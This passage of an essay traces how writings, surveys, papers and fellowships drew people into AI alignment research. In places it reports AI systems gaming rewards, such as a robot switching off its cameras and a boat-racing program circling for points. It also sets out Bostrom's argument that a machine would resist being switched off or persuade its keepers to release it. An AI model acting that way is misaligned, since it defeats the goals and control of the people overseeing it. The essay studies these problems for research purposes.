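Soares told the story again about a year later in *On saving the world*. He says he distrusted his sudden change of mind and spent many months checking it, partly because he had heard about the problem from only one author. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. He had spent nine years failing to find people who took his plans seriously, and discovering that MIRI had already found such people was "like skipping ahead ten years". He also knew that his next step was to study logic, decision theory and many mathematics textbooks. In June 2015 he became MIRI's executive director.

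Soares's second account leaves out the 2008 reading and the novel, so he seems to come across LessWrong for the first time during his research. Everything in it may be true, but within about a year he had dropped two of the three encounters that led nowhere. We know about them only because he had written them down earlier. In a 2011 survey of the novel's readers, Soares would have been one of the many who read it and carried on as before.

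He was also already looking for a cause. He wrote that his passion was "merely redirected", so the essays changed what he worked on but not how hard he worked. Without them, he would probably have found some other large problem. He would have been less likely to find this one, because few other people were writing about it in 2012.

### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

In the novel Soares had put aside, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry tests spells by experiment. Yudkowsky wrote its 660,000 words between 2010 and 2015, "explicitly as a recruiting tool", according to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*. Little of the story is directly about AI, and its main effect was to get people to read the essays.

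Sonia Joseph, whom Businessweek profiled in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* four times in her teens, starting at 14. It led her to Eliezer Yudkowsky's other writing. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who graduated from Grinnell College in 2016, returned there to speak and advised students to read the novel. He warned them that this would sound silly and said there were other ways to get the same benefits. In a LessWrong comment, Turner had explained that the novel makes people want to read Yudkowsky's Sequences, which look opaque at first. He had a set printed and bound for his younger brother, who was about to start college.

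These readers were young, like Watson when he read Schrödinger, and had no career to give up. Teenagers who like the book have years to choose a degree relevant to alignment. They are also hard to count as recruits, because by the time they start work, the novel is one of many influences.

### Superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published and which cites the academic literature, reached people who would not have read Harry Potter fan fiction. Bostrom argues that a machine can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine may not have goals we consider sensible. He then argues that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would therefore resist anyone who tried to stop it, and could use the atoms in our bodies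 as material.

Much of the rest of the book is about why the obvious remedies fail. A machine told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one that is locked up may persuade somebody to let it out. Readers could use these chapters as a rough guide to the problems that needed solving, but would find no experiments to run, because nobody in 2014 had a machine that could be tested for such behaviour.

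Ian Hogarth finished *Superintelligence* on a flight, wrote down what had struck him, and posted it for a few friends as *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. In 2023 Hogarth, an entrepreneur and investor, became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute. But by then ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and the government might have picked him even if he hadn't read the book.

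Some readers pushed back, including Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company and had long wanted to build machines with general intelligence. His review, titled *Superintelligence* like Bostrom's book, spends more than thirty pages on Bostrom, Yudkowsky's collected essays and two other thinkers (Goertzel, 2015). He read Bostrom as saying that governments should heavily regulate work on such machines and perhaps restrict it to researchers they had approved. Goertzel went on trying to build them after reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky closely.

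The ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also reached people who never read the book. In 2015 Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why published a long illustrated essay that drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The day the second part appeared, Ryan posted *The AI Revolution* on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He noted that the first part had 22,000 shares and predicted that the essay would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for the next few years, with *Superintelligence* as the book-length companion.

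### What 217 people said in 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk, surveyed people it thought likely to do a great deal of good. Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, describes them as mostly working on or interested in "longtermist" causes, meaning those that could affect the distant future. These included AI risk, pandemics and building up the movement itself, so the survey was not limited to alignment researchers. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the method, 217 of the 242 people invited responded, and they received $200 for a survey that took about three hours.

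The survey measured influence in four ways. It began with open questions about what had most increased the good that respondents expected to do, and each person picked the four most important answers. The 867 answers included things as broad as a supportive family. The second measure counted every mention in the open answers, however minor. Respondents then rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, writings and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" scored 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Finally, they named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

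Open Philanthropy reports roughly how the credit divided.

| | Among the 34 listed items | With direct contact counted |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Books, essays and other writings | 20–30% | 15% |
| Local groups and online forums | 10–20% | 10% |
| Particular people, such as friends and advisers | not counted | 30% |

The share for writings fell to 15% almost entirely because the right-hand column also counts conversations. Without the people category, the other three shares in that column add up to 65%. Writings make up 15/65 of that, or 23%, and organisations make up 40/65, or 62%. Both figures are within the ranges on the left, so counting conversations reduced the other shares by about the same proportion.

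The right-hand column also leaves out most of the answers. It comes only from the four-answers question, and respondents named a particular person or something on the list in only about 38% of those answers. Writings therefore made up about 6% of all the answers, or about 50 of 867. The rest included medical school, a generally altruistic outlook, and vaguer entries such as "EA community".

Still, the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Peter Singer each got more credit than some organisations on the list. Singer is a moral philosopher who argues that the rich should do far more for distant strangers. The organisations had staff and had to keep spending to have any effect, whereas people go on discovering an essay after its author has stopped working on it.

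The survey asked separately how people had first encountered these ideas. According to Open Philanthropy, another person was involved in some way in 36% of cases. When a friend had mentioned the Harry Potter novel to someone who then read all of it and moved on to LessWrong, the person sorting the answers credited the novel. He reasoned that any friend could have made the recommendation but "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". That is a sensible rule for comparing books with friends, but it doesn't show how many people would have opened the book if no friend had suggested it.

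Wait But Why introduced more respondents to the ideas than the foundation expected, half as many as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. More respondents first met the ideas in a school or university class than through Bostrom's own work. The median respondent was 20 when they first met the ideas, and the median year was 2015. The typical respondent then seems to have taken two to four years to become known to the foundation's advisers, which gave organisations plenty of time to earn their larger share of the credit.

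### Answers that changed with the question

The foundation describes many of the survey's faults in its write-up. It chose the respondents with the help of advisers, some of whom worked for organisations listed in the survey, and leaders of several of the listed organisations commented on the questions. The foundation could also see who gave each answer, and it was the main source of money for much of the field. Respondents therefore had a reason to speak well of the organisations it supports, and somewhat less reason to overpraise a defunct website or a novel.

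Open Philanthropy's own ranking suggests how much the question format could matter. It came first or second among 34 items when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th on the open questions. The foundation advised readers to more or less ignore its position, partly because some respondents may have been thanking it for funding other items on the list.

Other items also changed rank with the question format. Local effective altruism groups, for example, came first or joint first on the open questions but fourth or seventh when people worked from the list. The foundation, which pointed out that respondents were "humans filling out very long web forms", also looked closely at 50 of them. It found that about a fifth had named one listed item among the most important things in their lives, then preferred a different one when asked to choose from the list.

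The points were also somewhat arbitrary. If five people say a book helped them a lot, at 10 points each, and 45 say a newsletter helped slightly, at 1 point each, the book wins by 50 points to 45. If "helped a lot" were worth 8 points, the newsletter would win by 45 to 40. The ranking of a book that greatly helps a few people therefore depends heavily on how many points "helped a lot" is worth.

The survey still has no comparison group. Rose says that the data are about success stories. Nobody surveyed people who had read *Superintelligence* and stayed in other careers, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for the book. The survey also adopted the foundation's view of what counted as good and asked what had helped people do more of it, rather than what had brought them into alignment.

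I trust the survey for the rough order of the categories, since organisations got more credit than writings however the foundation asked the question. I don't think it is precise enough to distinguish 20% from 30%.

### Readers who went to build it

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, was on the list. It did much better when the foundation gave extra weight to the respondents whose careers it valued most, largely because OpenAI's own employees got high weights and rated the company highly. Yudkowsky considers the founding of OpenAI a disaster, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, says Yudkowsky helped to bring it about.

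In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly what people can. He said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in the subject, had helped the London company DeepMind get funding, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reprints the message, treats it as Altman's reply to a critic who had more or less blamed him for the coming end of the human race. Altman may therefore have exaggerated Yudkowsky's influence to annoy him.

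In a 2015 post that LessWrong copied as *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman warned that a machine could wipe us out without hating us while pursuing some other goal, much as we wash our hands without wishing bacteria ill. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". He had therefore taken in the argument, or at least Bostrom's version of it, before he helped start OpenAI that December.

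The reasons OpenAI's founders gave at the time also read like an answer to Bostrom's worry that a single machine or group could get control of everything. *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quotes an interview in which Elon Musk, Altman's co-chair, said that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that many was probably better. Altman talked about giving individuals more power. Spreading the technology widely is one possible response to Bostrom's worry, but the essay calls it a terrible one and illustrates this with a fable in which both hemispheres are destroyed.

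According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. He did this through personal connections, so it isn't evidence of how his essays affected readers. One of the founders, Shane Legg, got his ideas about when human-level AI would arrive from a book much more cheerful than Yudkowsky's essays, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg told TIME that he first put the odds that it would arrive by 2028 at 50% more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read the book.

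Benjamin Mann is the clearest case of a reader who joined an AI laboratory because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a July interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he says that he grew up on science fiction and never found thinking machines hard to imagine, but that the danger "really became real" when he read the book in about 2016. He "immediately decided" that he had to join OpenAI, which he knew of only because a friend knew one of its founders. There he became a joint first author of the paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, and gave demonstrations that helped raise a billion dollars from Microsoft. At the end of 2020 he left with several colleagues, who felt that safety was not the company's top priority, and they founded Anthropic, which also builds some of the most powerful models.

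Mann is hard to classify as a recruit to either alignment or AI development. He joined OpenAI because he was worried about alignment and has worked on it since, but he has also done a great deal to make AI more powerful. He gave this account nine years later, and his company depends on the idea that people worried about the technology should build it themselves. But his reading of the book is a natural one. *Superintelligence* argues that whoever develops superintelligence first may decide everything that follows, and an engineer who believed this in 2016 could more easily find a job at an AI laboratory than a research problem in alignment.

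OpenAI might have existed even without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, neural networks had been improving quickly for several years, and many people with money had noticed. The writings may have affected who founded the company and its stated purpose more than whether somebody built large models.

### The popular works of 2025

Two widely read works of 2025 made the danger sound much closer. *AI 2027*, published in April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, narrates the next few years almost month by month, and in one ending AI kills everyone. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said the following month that he had read it. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. Thirteen years earlier, Soares had been looking up quantum physics on Yudkowsky's website.

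In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reports that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that Audible and *The New Yorker* put it among the best of the year. These results show how much attention the book received, not how many researchers it recruited. MIRI wanted governments to stop the race to superintelligence more than it wanted new researchers, and by then it had one team to alert the public and another to help policymakers. A reader whom the book fully convinced might reasonably write to a senator instead of learning to study neural networks.

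There is much less evidence that either work changed anyone's career than that people noticed them. One reader, cipher, complained about simplistic arguments after reading 49 of the book's 233 pages, but finished it and wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* that the book had changed his or her mind. That is a dated record of a changed opinion, which we lack for most of Schrödinger's readers, but it does not show that cipher changed careers.

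People's first contact with the subject had begun to shift before these books came out. In the larger 2020 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities ran and anyone could take, about 7% of effective altruists said they had first heard of the movement through a podcast, compared with about 2% in Open Philanthropy's invited group. The figure was 3% among those who had got involved before 2017. Open Philanthropy attributes most of the rise to Sam Harris's podcast. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, after which people could learn from ordinary news coverage that AI might be dangerous.

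People can be interested in AI safety without knowing much about it. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes calls that its writer offered to interested people outside the field, about 11 of 27 of which had taken place when the piece was published. The writer had expected to talk mostly to people who had read a book such as *Superintelligence*, or an article, and needed help with the next step, but many of the callers needed a basic introduction first.

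Recent personal accounts usually include a book partway through. In *AI Safety Alignment*, Roman describes switching during his physics doctorate to an adviser who was moving into machine learning. He had been reading Yudkowsky for years and was pleased to find it useful. By 2021 he had about five papers and knew the current methods, so he could already do the work when Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* revived his old interest.

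A software engineer who writes as brend0nc started worrying about AI in 2018, after reading Isaac Asimov and later Yudkowsky, but did nothing about it for a few years. Blogs and LessWrong gave him a sense of the field. He says a technical course from the training organisation BlueDot, of a kind Soares did not have in 2012, "gave me a way in", and a conversation persuaded him that he ought to help.

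AI alignment also offers newcomers much more to do than it once did. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field no longer needs everyone to be "a conceptual self-starter, theorist mathematician, or a policy person". Wiblin recalls in his introduction that for years the work mostly meant theorising or trying to make other people care, with little feedback. Much of the new work calls for machine-learning researchers, who have tended to prefer introductory readings by their own colleagues when asked to rate them.

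## Technical papers and machine-learning researchers' entry into alignment

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules. In 2016 few of its researchers worked on alignment, and those who had read about the dangers of AI often could not see where to start. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who was then at Google and later co-founded Anthropic, had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In a conversation that summer (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), he called their work "quite thought provoking" but said he wanted to study failures in the kinds of system that people were already building.

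Amodei was blunter in his 2017 interview with Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He said that writers on AI safety discussed the incentives of imaginary machines so abstractly that nothing they described seemed "actionable". Meanwhile, he kept seeing real programs fail. A speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech worked very well for Americans and terribly for people with British or Indian accents. Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, partly because most of the people in its training photos were white, and it gave no warning that it was unsure.

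### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems that its six authors considered "ready for experimentation today". They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper dealt with accidents, in which a system intended for some task does something harmful that its designer did not expect.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by cause. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. The right score may be impractical to calculate often, for instance because a person has to check the result. Or the objective may be fine, but the system may still do harm while it is learning or when it meets something its training did not cover. The paper divides five problems among these categories and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning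 robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot keep asking people what they own |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked in a factory |

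Yudkowsky's story about the burning building makes much the same point as the vase example. Amodei and colleagues then asked how a programmer might prevent the accident. One idea is to take away points for changing the surroundings. In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 if it takes the longer route around the vase. Without a penalty, it goes straight through, because that scores 10 and going around scores 9. If it also loses 2 points for each object it moves, going straight through scores 10 − 4 = 6, because it moves both the box and the vase. Going around scores 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, so the robot avoids the vase.

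The penalty for changing the room causes a new problem when a colleague puts down a cup of coffee, because the robot can win back 2 points by taking the cup away. A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The cup would be there anyway, so the robot has no reason to touch it. But standing still may be dangerous if the robot is holding something heavy, and the programmer still has to decide whether a spinning fan counts as constant change or no change.

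In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that a graduate student could start within a week. One would put a learning program in a simple simulated room, scatter vases differently each time, and test whether it learned to avoid them without being told. For scalable oversight, they proposed a program that learns a video game while seeing its real score only occasionally. For distributional shift, they wanted a speech recogniser that could tell when it was probably wrong. Researchers could tell whether such experiments had worked, which Wiener's readers in 1948 could rarely do.

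### Winning over colleagues

Amodei told Wiblin that many machine-learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines turning malevolent, or worried that discussing it would feed that fear. He considered this "a silly state of affairs", so he and his co-authors avoided discussing superintelligence as far as they could. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the Google post announcing the paper, Chris Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and promised to ground the subject in real research.

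In a filmed conversation that Anthropic published, one of the company's co-founders described the paper as "almost a kind of political project". He had spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain, Google's machine-learning laboratory, to build support for publishing it. The aim was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable, many of them from existing papers, and to have credible authors from several institutions sign the list. In his view, the choice of problems "hasn't held up that well", but he valued the paper for establishing that the subject was real.

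This recollection comes from friends of the project, in a film their company made, but few people would invent the admission that the problems were not quite the right ones. It also complicates any contrast between technical and popular writing, because researchers might have accepted a weaker list from the same authors more readily than a better one from strangers.

Another co-founder, who had come from physics, thought AI researchers resisted because they had lived through "AI winters", when grand promises failed and funding fell, and had become afraid of ambitious ideas. To worry about very powerful AI, researchers first had to believe it was possible, which sounded like the kind of boast that had embarrassed the field before.

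The authors acknowledged that two of them had written about safety online and that the posts had inspired parts of the paper. Its discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily on one of these posts. An idea could therefore start in a blog post and reach a machine-learning laboratory as a research problem with references.

### Who took up the problems

Amodei told his interviewer in August 2016 that since he joined OpenAI that summer, several people, both newcomers to machine learning and established researchers, had told him they wanted to work on these topics. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of warnings about long-term risk, had said of the paper's authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Both statements date from within about two months of publication, before anyone knew whether the paper would matter. But Amodei was one of its authors, and the people who approached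 him may not have gone on to work on these topics.

A year later, in July 2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. Amodei said that many colleagues cared about safety but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He had hoped the paper would persuade them otherwise. Some were convinced, but others replied that the new work was ordinary machine learning and that they could not see its connection to human-level AI.

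The clearest direct follow-up is a 2017 paper by Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences. It addressed the problem that nobody can write a formula for a good conversation or a helpful assistant. In their method, a program starts by acting at random, and a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second program uses many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and the first program then tries to score well on those predictions. The person keeps comparing new clips, and so can correct the program as it improves.

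OpenAI also gave a visible example of reward hacking by training a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there, collecting points without finishing the race. Designers elsewhere built the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated environments for testing programs. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the 2016 paper a landmark, describes one in which a program has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot undo.

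By then many people used the list to organise the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a commonly cited classification distilled from a survey of 170 papers. The paper tests three of the problems against real cases and argues that the list misses important parts of those cases. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses it alongside a later list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system.

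None of this shows how many people changed direction. Machine-learning researchers were already studying safe exploration and distributional shift, and some could have continued the same work and cited a new paper in the introduction. Chemists did something similar when they began to call their work nanotechnology. The experiments on side effects and reward hacking are stronger evidence of a change in direction, since Amodei and colleagues found much less earlier work on those problems.

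Anthropic's co-founders recalled that they built bigger language models at OpenAI largely because the early ones were not capable enough to learn well from human feedback. People who came to the subject through safety, such as Benjamin Mann, who joined OpenAI because of Bostrom's book, thus ended up making AI more powerful.

### Different advice for different people

Another account in the co-founders' conversation shows that newcomers also needed to learn how they could contribute. One founder, who had a background in start-ups, decided in 2016 that he wanted to help with AI safety, though he was "not great at math". Some of his advisers told him he would have to be very good at decision theory, the mathematics of choice that Soares had studied before joining MIRI. Others did not expect powerful AI at all. After hesitating for about six months, he wrote to people at OpenAI, who told him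 he could help by doing engineering, and he joined.

The other had been a journalist. He printed out technical papers to read at home, including Amodei's on speech recognition, and concluded that "something completely crazy is happening here". In 2016 he resigned to work in AI, although people wrote to tell him that he was making the worst mistake of his life. Technical papers drew him into a new field, as a popular book had drawn Wilkins, but he was unusual in reading them after work, and he had reported on the subject for years.

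### What 97 researchers said they would need

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five on informal recommendations. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They were split fairly evenly on the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended.

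Gates asked 55 of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 (24%) showed some interest. But Gates tended not to ask people who had already dismissed the arguments. If none of the other 42 were interested, the figure for all 97 would be 13%. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who were not interested said they wanted to see the danger in current systems first. "Concrete Problems" had taken that approach six years earlier, but many of these researchers did not know that anyone had tried it.

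Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are large effects for a single conversation, but the researchers were reporting to their interviewer, and politeness probably raised the figures. Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed, so it is impossible to know how many would have changed their minds anyway during a year of rapid progress in AI. ChatGPT, at least, can't explain the answers, because it was released that November, after the follow-up.

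Conversation has an advantage over text because an interviewer can respond to a person's actual objections, while a writer has to guess them. Thirty of Gates's interviewees began by saying that human-level AI would never happen, and 9 of them later gave a date for it.

### Eight introductions

Later that year Gates and Collin Burns tested written and recorded introductions in a pilot study. They chose authors at random from the 2021 programmes of three machine-learning conferences, and 28 took part. These participants rated eight introductions from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings to rank the introductions.

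| Place | Introduction | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More Is Different for AI" (opening posts) | Jacob Steinhardt |
| 2 | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | Vael Gates |
| 3 | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Sam Bowman |
| 4 | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | John Schulman |
| 5 | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Stuart Russell |
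| 6 | "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | Paul Christiano |
| 7 | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Ajeya Cotra |
| 8 | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | Joe Carlsmith |

Gates concluded that researchers preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to more philosophical material. In comments, they complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or human extinction. They wanted experimental evidence and the views of people who worked in AI. Gates noted that the last three pieces were popular among effective altruists, who might therefore be recommending the wrong introductions to their colleagues.

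The ranking supports this only roughly. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano all co-wrote "Concrete Problems", yet Christiano came sixth. Gates, who ran the study and was not a machine-learning researcher, came second. Gates's talk reported what other machine-learning researchers had said in the interviews, which may explain its success, but the participants also knew that Gates was asking for the ratings.

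With 28 people giving ratings, a difference of one place in the ranking means very little. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by 1.5 points (an assumed figure), the average for each piece would be uncertain by about half a point either way. Gates treated several pieces as tied, and only the gap between the top and bottom of the list means much.

A commenter on the study pointed out a more basic limitation, which is that Gates and Burns had measured how much people liked a piece, agreed with it and learned from it, so an article that said nothing about AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's winning series comes close to this, since it mostly argues that larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways and discusses the risks only in part of the last of its four posts. A researcher could enjoy the series, agree with all of it and continue the same work, whereas someone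 who disliked Carlsmith's talk would still have heard the full argument about AI risk.

In Steinhardt's favour, a reader who accepts that larger systems can surprise their makers may take the next argument about danger more seriously. Recruitment often takes several encounters, as it did for Soares. To find out whether that happens, Gates and Burns would have had to go back to the 28 a year or two later and ask what they were working on.

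### What experts knew in 2025

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether researchers knew the ideas of AI safety at all. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

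A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the principle behind Bostrom's paperclip machine. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Ignorance of specialist terms is common in any large subject, and about 40% of the same respondents did not know two fairly advanced ideas from machine learning itself. But scalable oversight had been on the 2016 list, and nine years later most of a group drawn largely from the list's intended field knew little or nothing about it.

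People who knew the safety ideas tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if people who were already worried were more likely to read about safety. Safety researchers know these terms from their jobs and are by far the most worried group, so including them would strengthen the link even if reading had changed nobody's mind.

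Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one short, randomly assigned excerpt. The excerpts came from Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", Bill Joy's *Wired* essay on dangerous technologies, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that did not mention human-level AI or extinction. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. Their opinions on risk moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance.

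If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear explanation by a leading textbook author should have helped more. But the readings took under five minutes, and only 87 people got past them, about 22 per text, which is too few to reliably detect a modest effect. Together with Gates's interviews, the result suggests that a brief reading has much less effect than a long conversation, although nobody has compared the two directly.

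Before they read anything, about 77% of respondents already thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The 10% who replied were probably more interested in the subject than those who ignored the email, but even allowing for that, a researcher in 2025 could raise it without the embarrassment Amodei had described.

### Senior researchers who changed their minds

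Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, now warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed it. Bengio has described a similar change of mind in the months after ChatGPT's release. The machines' performance persuaded both men. Field notes that ChatGPT also changed many other researchers' views of how close human-level AI was.

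Hinton explained his change of mind at the time, so the usual doubts about memory hardly apply. His change of mind could still have depended on the older writing. A researcher who sees a capable chatbot learns that powerful AI may come soon, but still needs a reason to think it would be hard to control. Bostrom, Russell and many others had supplied one by 2023. Once Hinton and Bengio had spoken, other researchers could hear the warning from the kind of people Gates's participants had asked to hear from.

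### Fellowships

Researchers who want to enter alignment can now apply to a training programme. The best-documented is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale group, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

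Many more people apply to MATS than get places. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120, roughly one in 18, received offers, of whom 108 accepted. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the applicants, or 26%, had applied before. Their difficulty is getting in, whereas a physicist excited by Schrödinger in 1946 had trouble finding out what to do next.

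The selection process also affects which outsiders can enter. For experimental projects, a language model scored each applicant's materials, giving 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills such as communication. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

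A hypothetical physicist scores 90 for research, 60 for technical skills and 80 for soft skills, while a machine-learning student scores 70, 80 and 80. Before the adjustment, the physicist leads by 78 to 75. If MATS classes the physicist's experience as distant, the research part falls from 45 points to 27, and the student leads by 75 to 60. The adjustment is a sensible way to choose people who will be productive within ten weeks, but it is harder on people like Wilkins or Engelbart, who came from elsewhere with little relevant experience. MATS says in a 2026 call for applications that it welcomes technical researchers who have no machine-learning experience but reason well, so mentors may make exceptions to the formula.

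On its website, MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Fellows get a stipend, housing, computing power and colleagues, which cover most of the steps into the field that a text cannot. But a programme that turns away 17 out of 18 applicants should have successful alumni whatever it teaches them. MATS's mentors rank their applicants, so somebody could compare those who just got a place with those who just missed one. Because the two groups would be similar, any later difference between them would be a fair estimate of what the fellowship added.

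Researchers could use the application forms to answer another old question. Applicants describe their background and motivation before they know whether they will get in, let alone succeed. Their statements were written at the time of 2,200 attempts to enter one field, including the failed ones, and nothing like them exists for molecular biology. Some applicants may still prefer to mention a technical paper over a Harry Potter story. In the 2020 survey, people who had already entered the field gave organisations more credit than writings.

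### A larger field, and machines that do research

By one rough estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on related subjects such as policy, up from 100. MATS's summer 2026 group was a fifth the size of the 2025 technical workforce, though some fellows were already part of that workforce.

Published papers suggest that much of the growth is happening outside dedicated safety organisations. A count that used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract found 9 on AI safety in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Organisations and funders dedicated to the subject produced or funded 5 of the 9 but only 150 of the 954, or 16%. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is vague, and some authors surely put "safety" in their titles because the word now attracts interest. Even so, most of these papers came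 from researchers who never needed a special institute and could take up a problem in their existing jobs, as Rivest did with public-key cryptography.

The people who made the count concluded that improving the quality and relevance of this research would do more good than adding researchers. MATS still wants more people, and in its call for summer 2026 it described reducing the risks from AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. It moved to three fellowships a year in 2026, and its autumn programme added a track for people who want to start organisations or build up the field.

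AI systems already do a growing share of research, which may change the calculation again. One hopeful argument is that, once they reach roughly human ability, a few months of their work could amount to millions of person-years of safety research. On that view, 120 more fellows would add almost nothing. Someone would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, though, and this could be difficult if the systems were slightly misaligned. MATS already uses a language model to screen applicants. It will open applications on 17 December for fellowships starting in June 2027.
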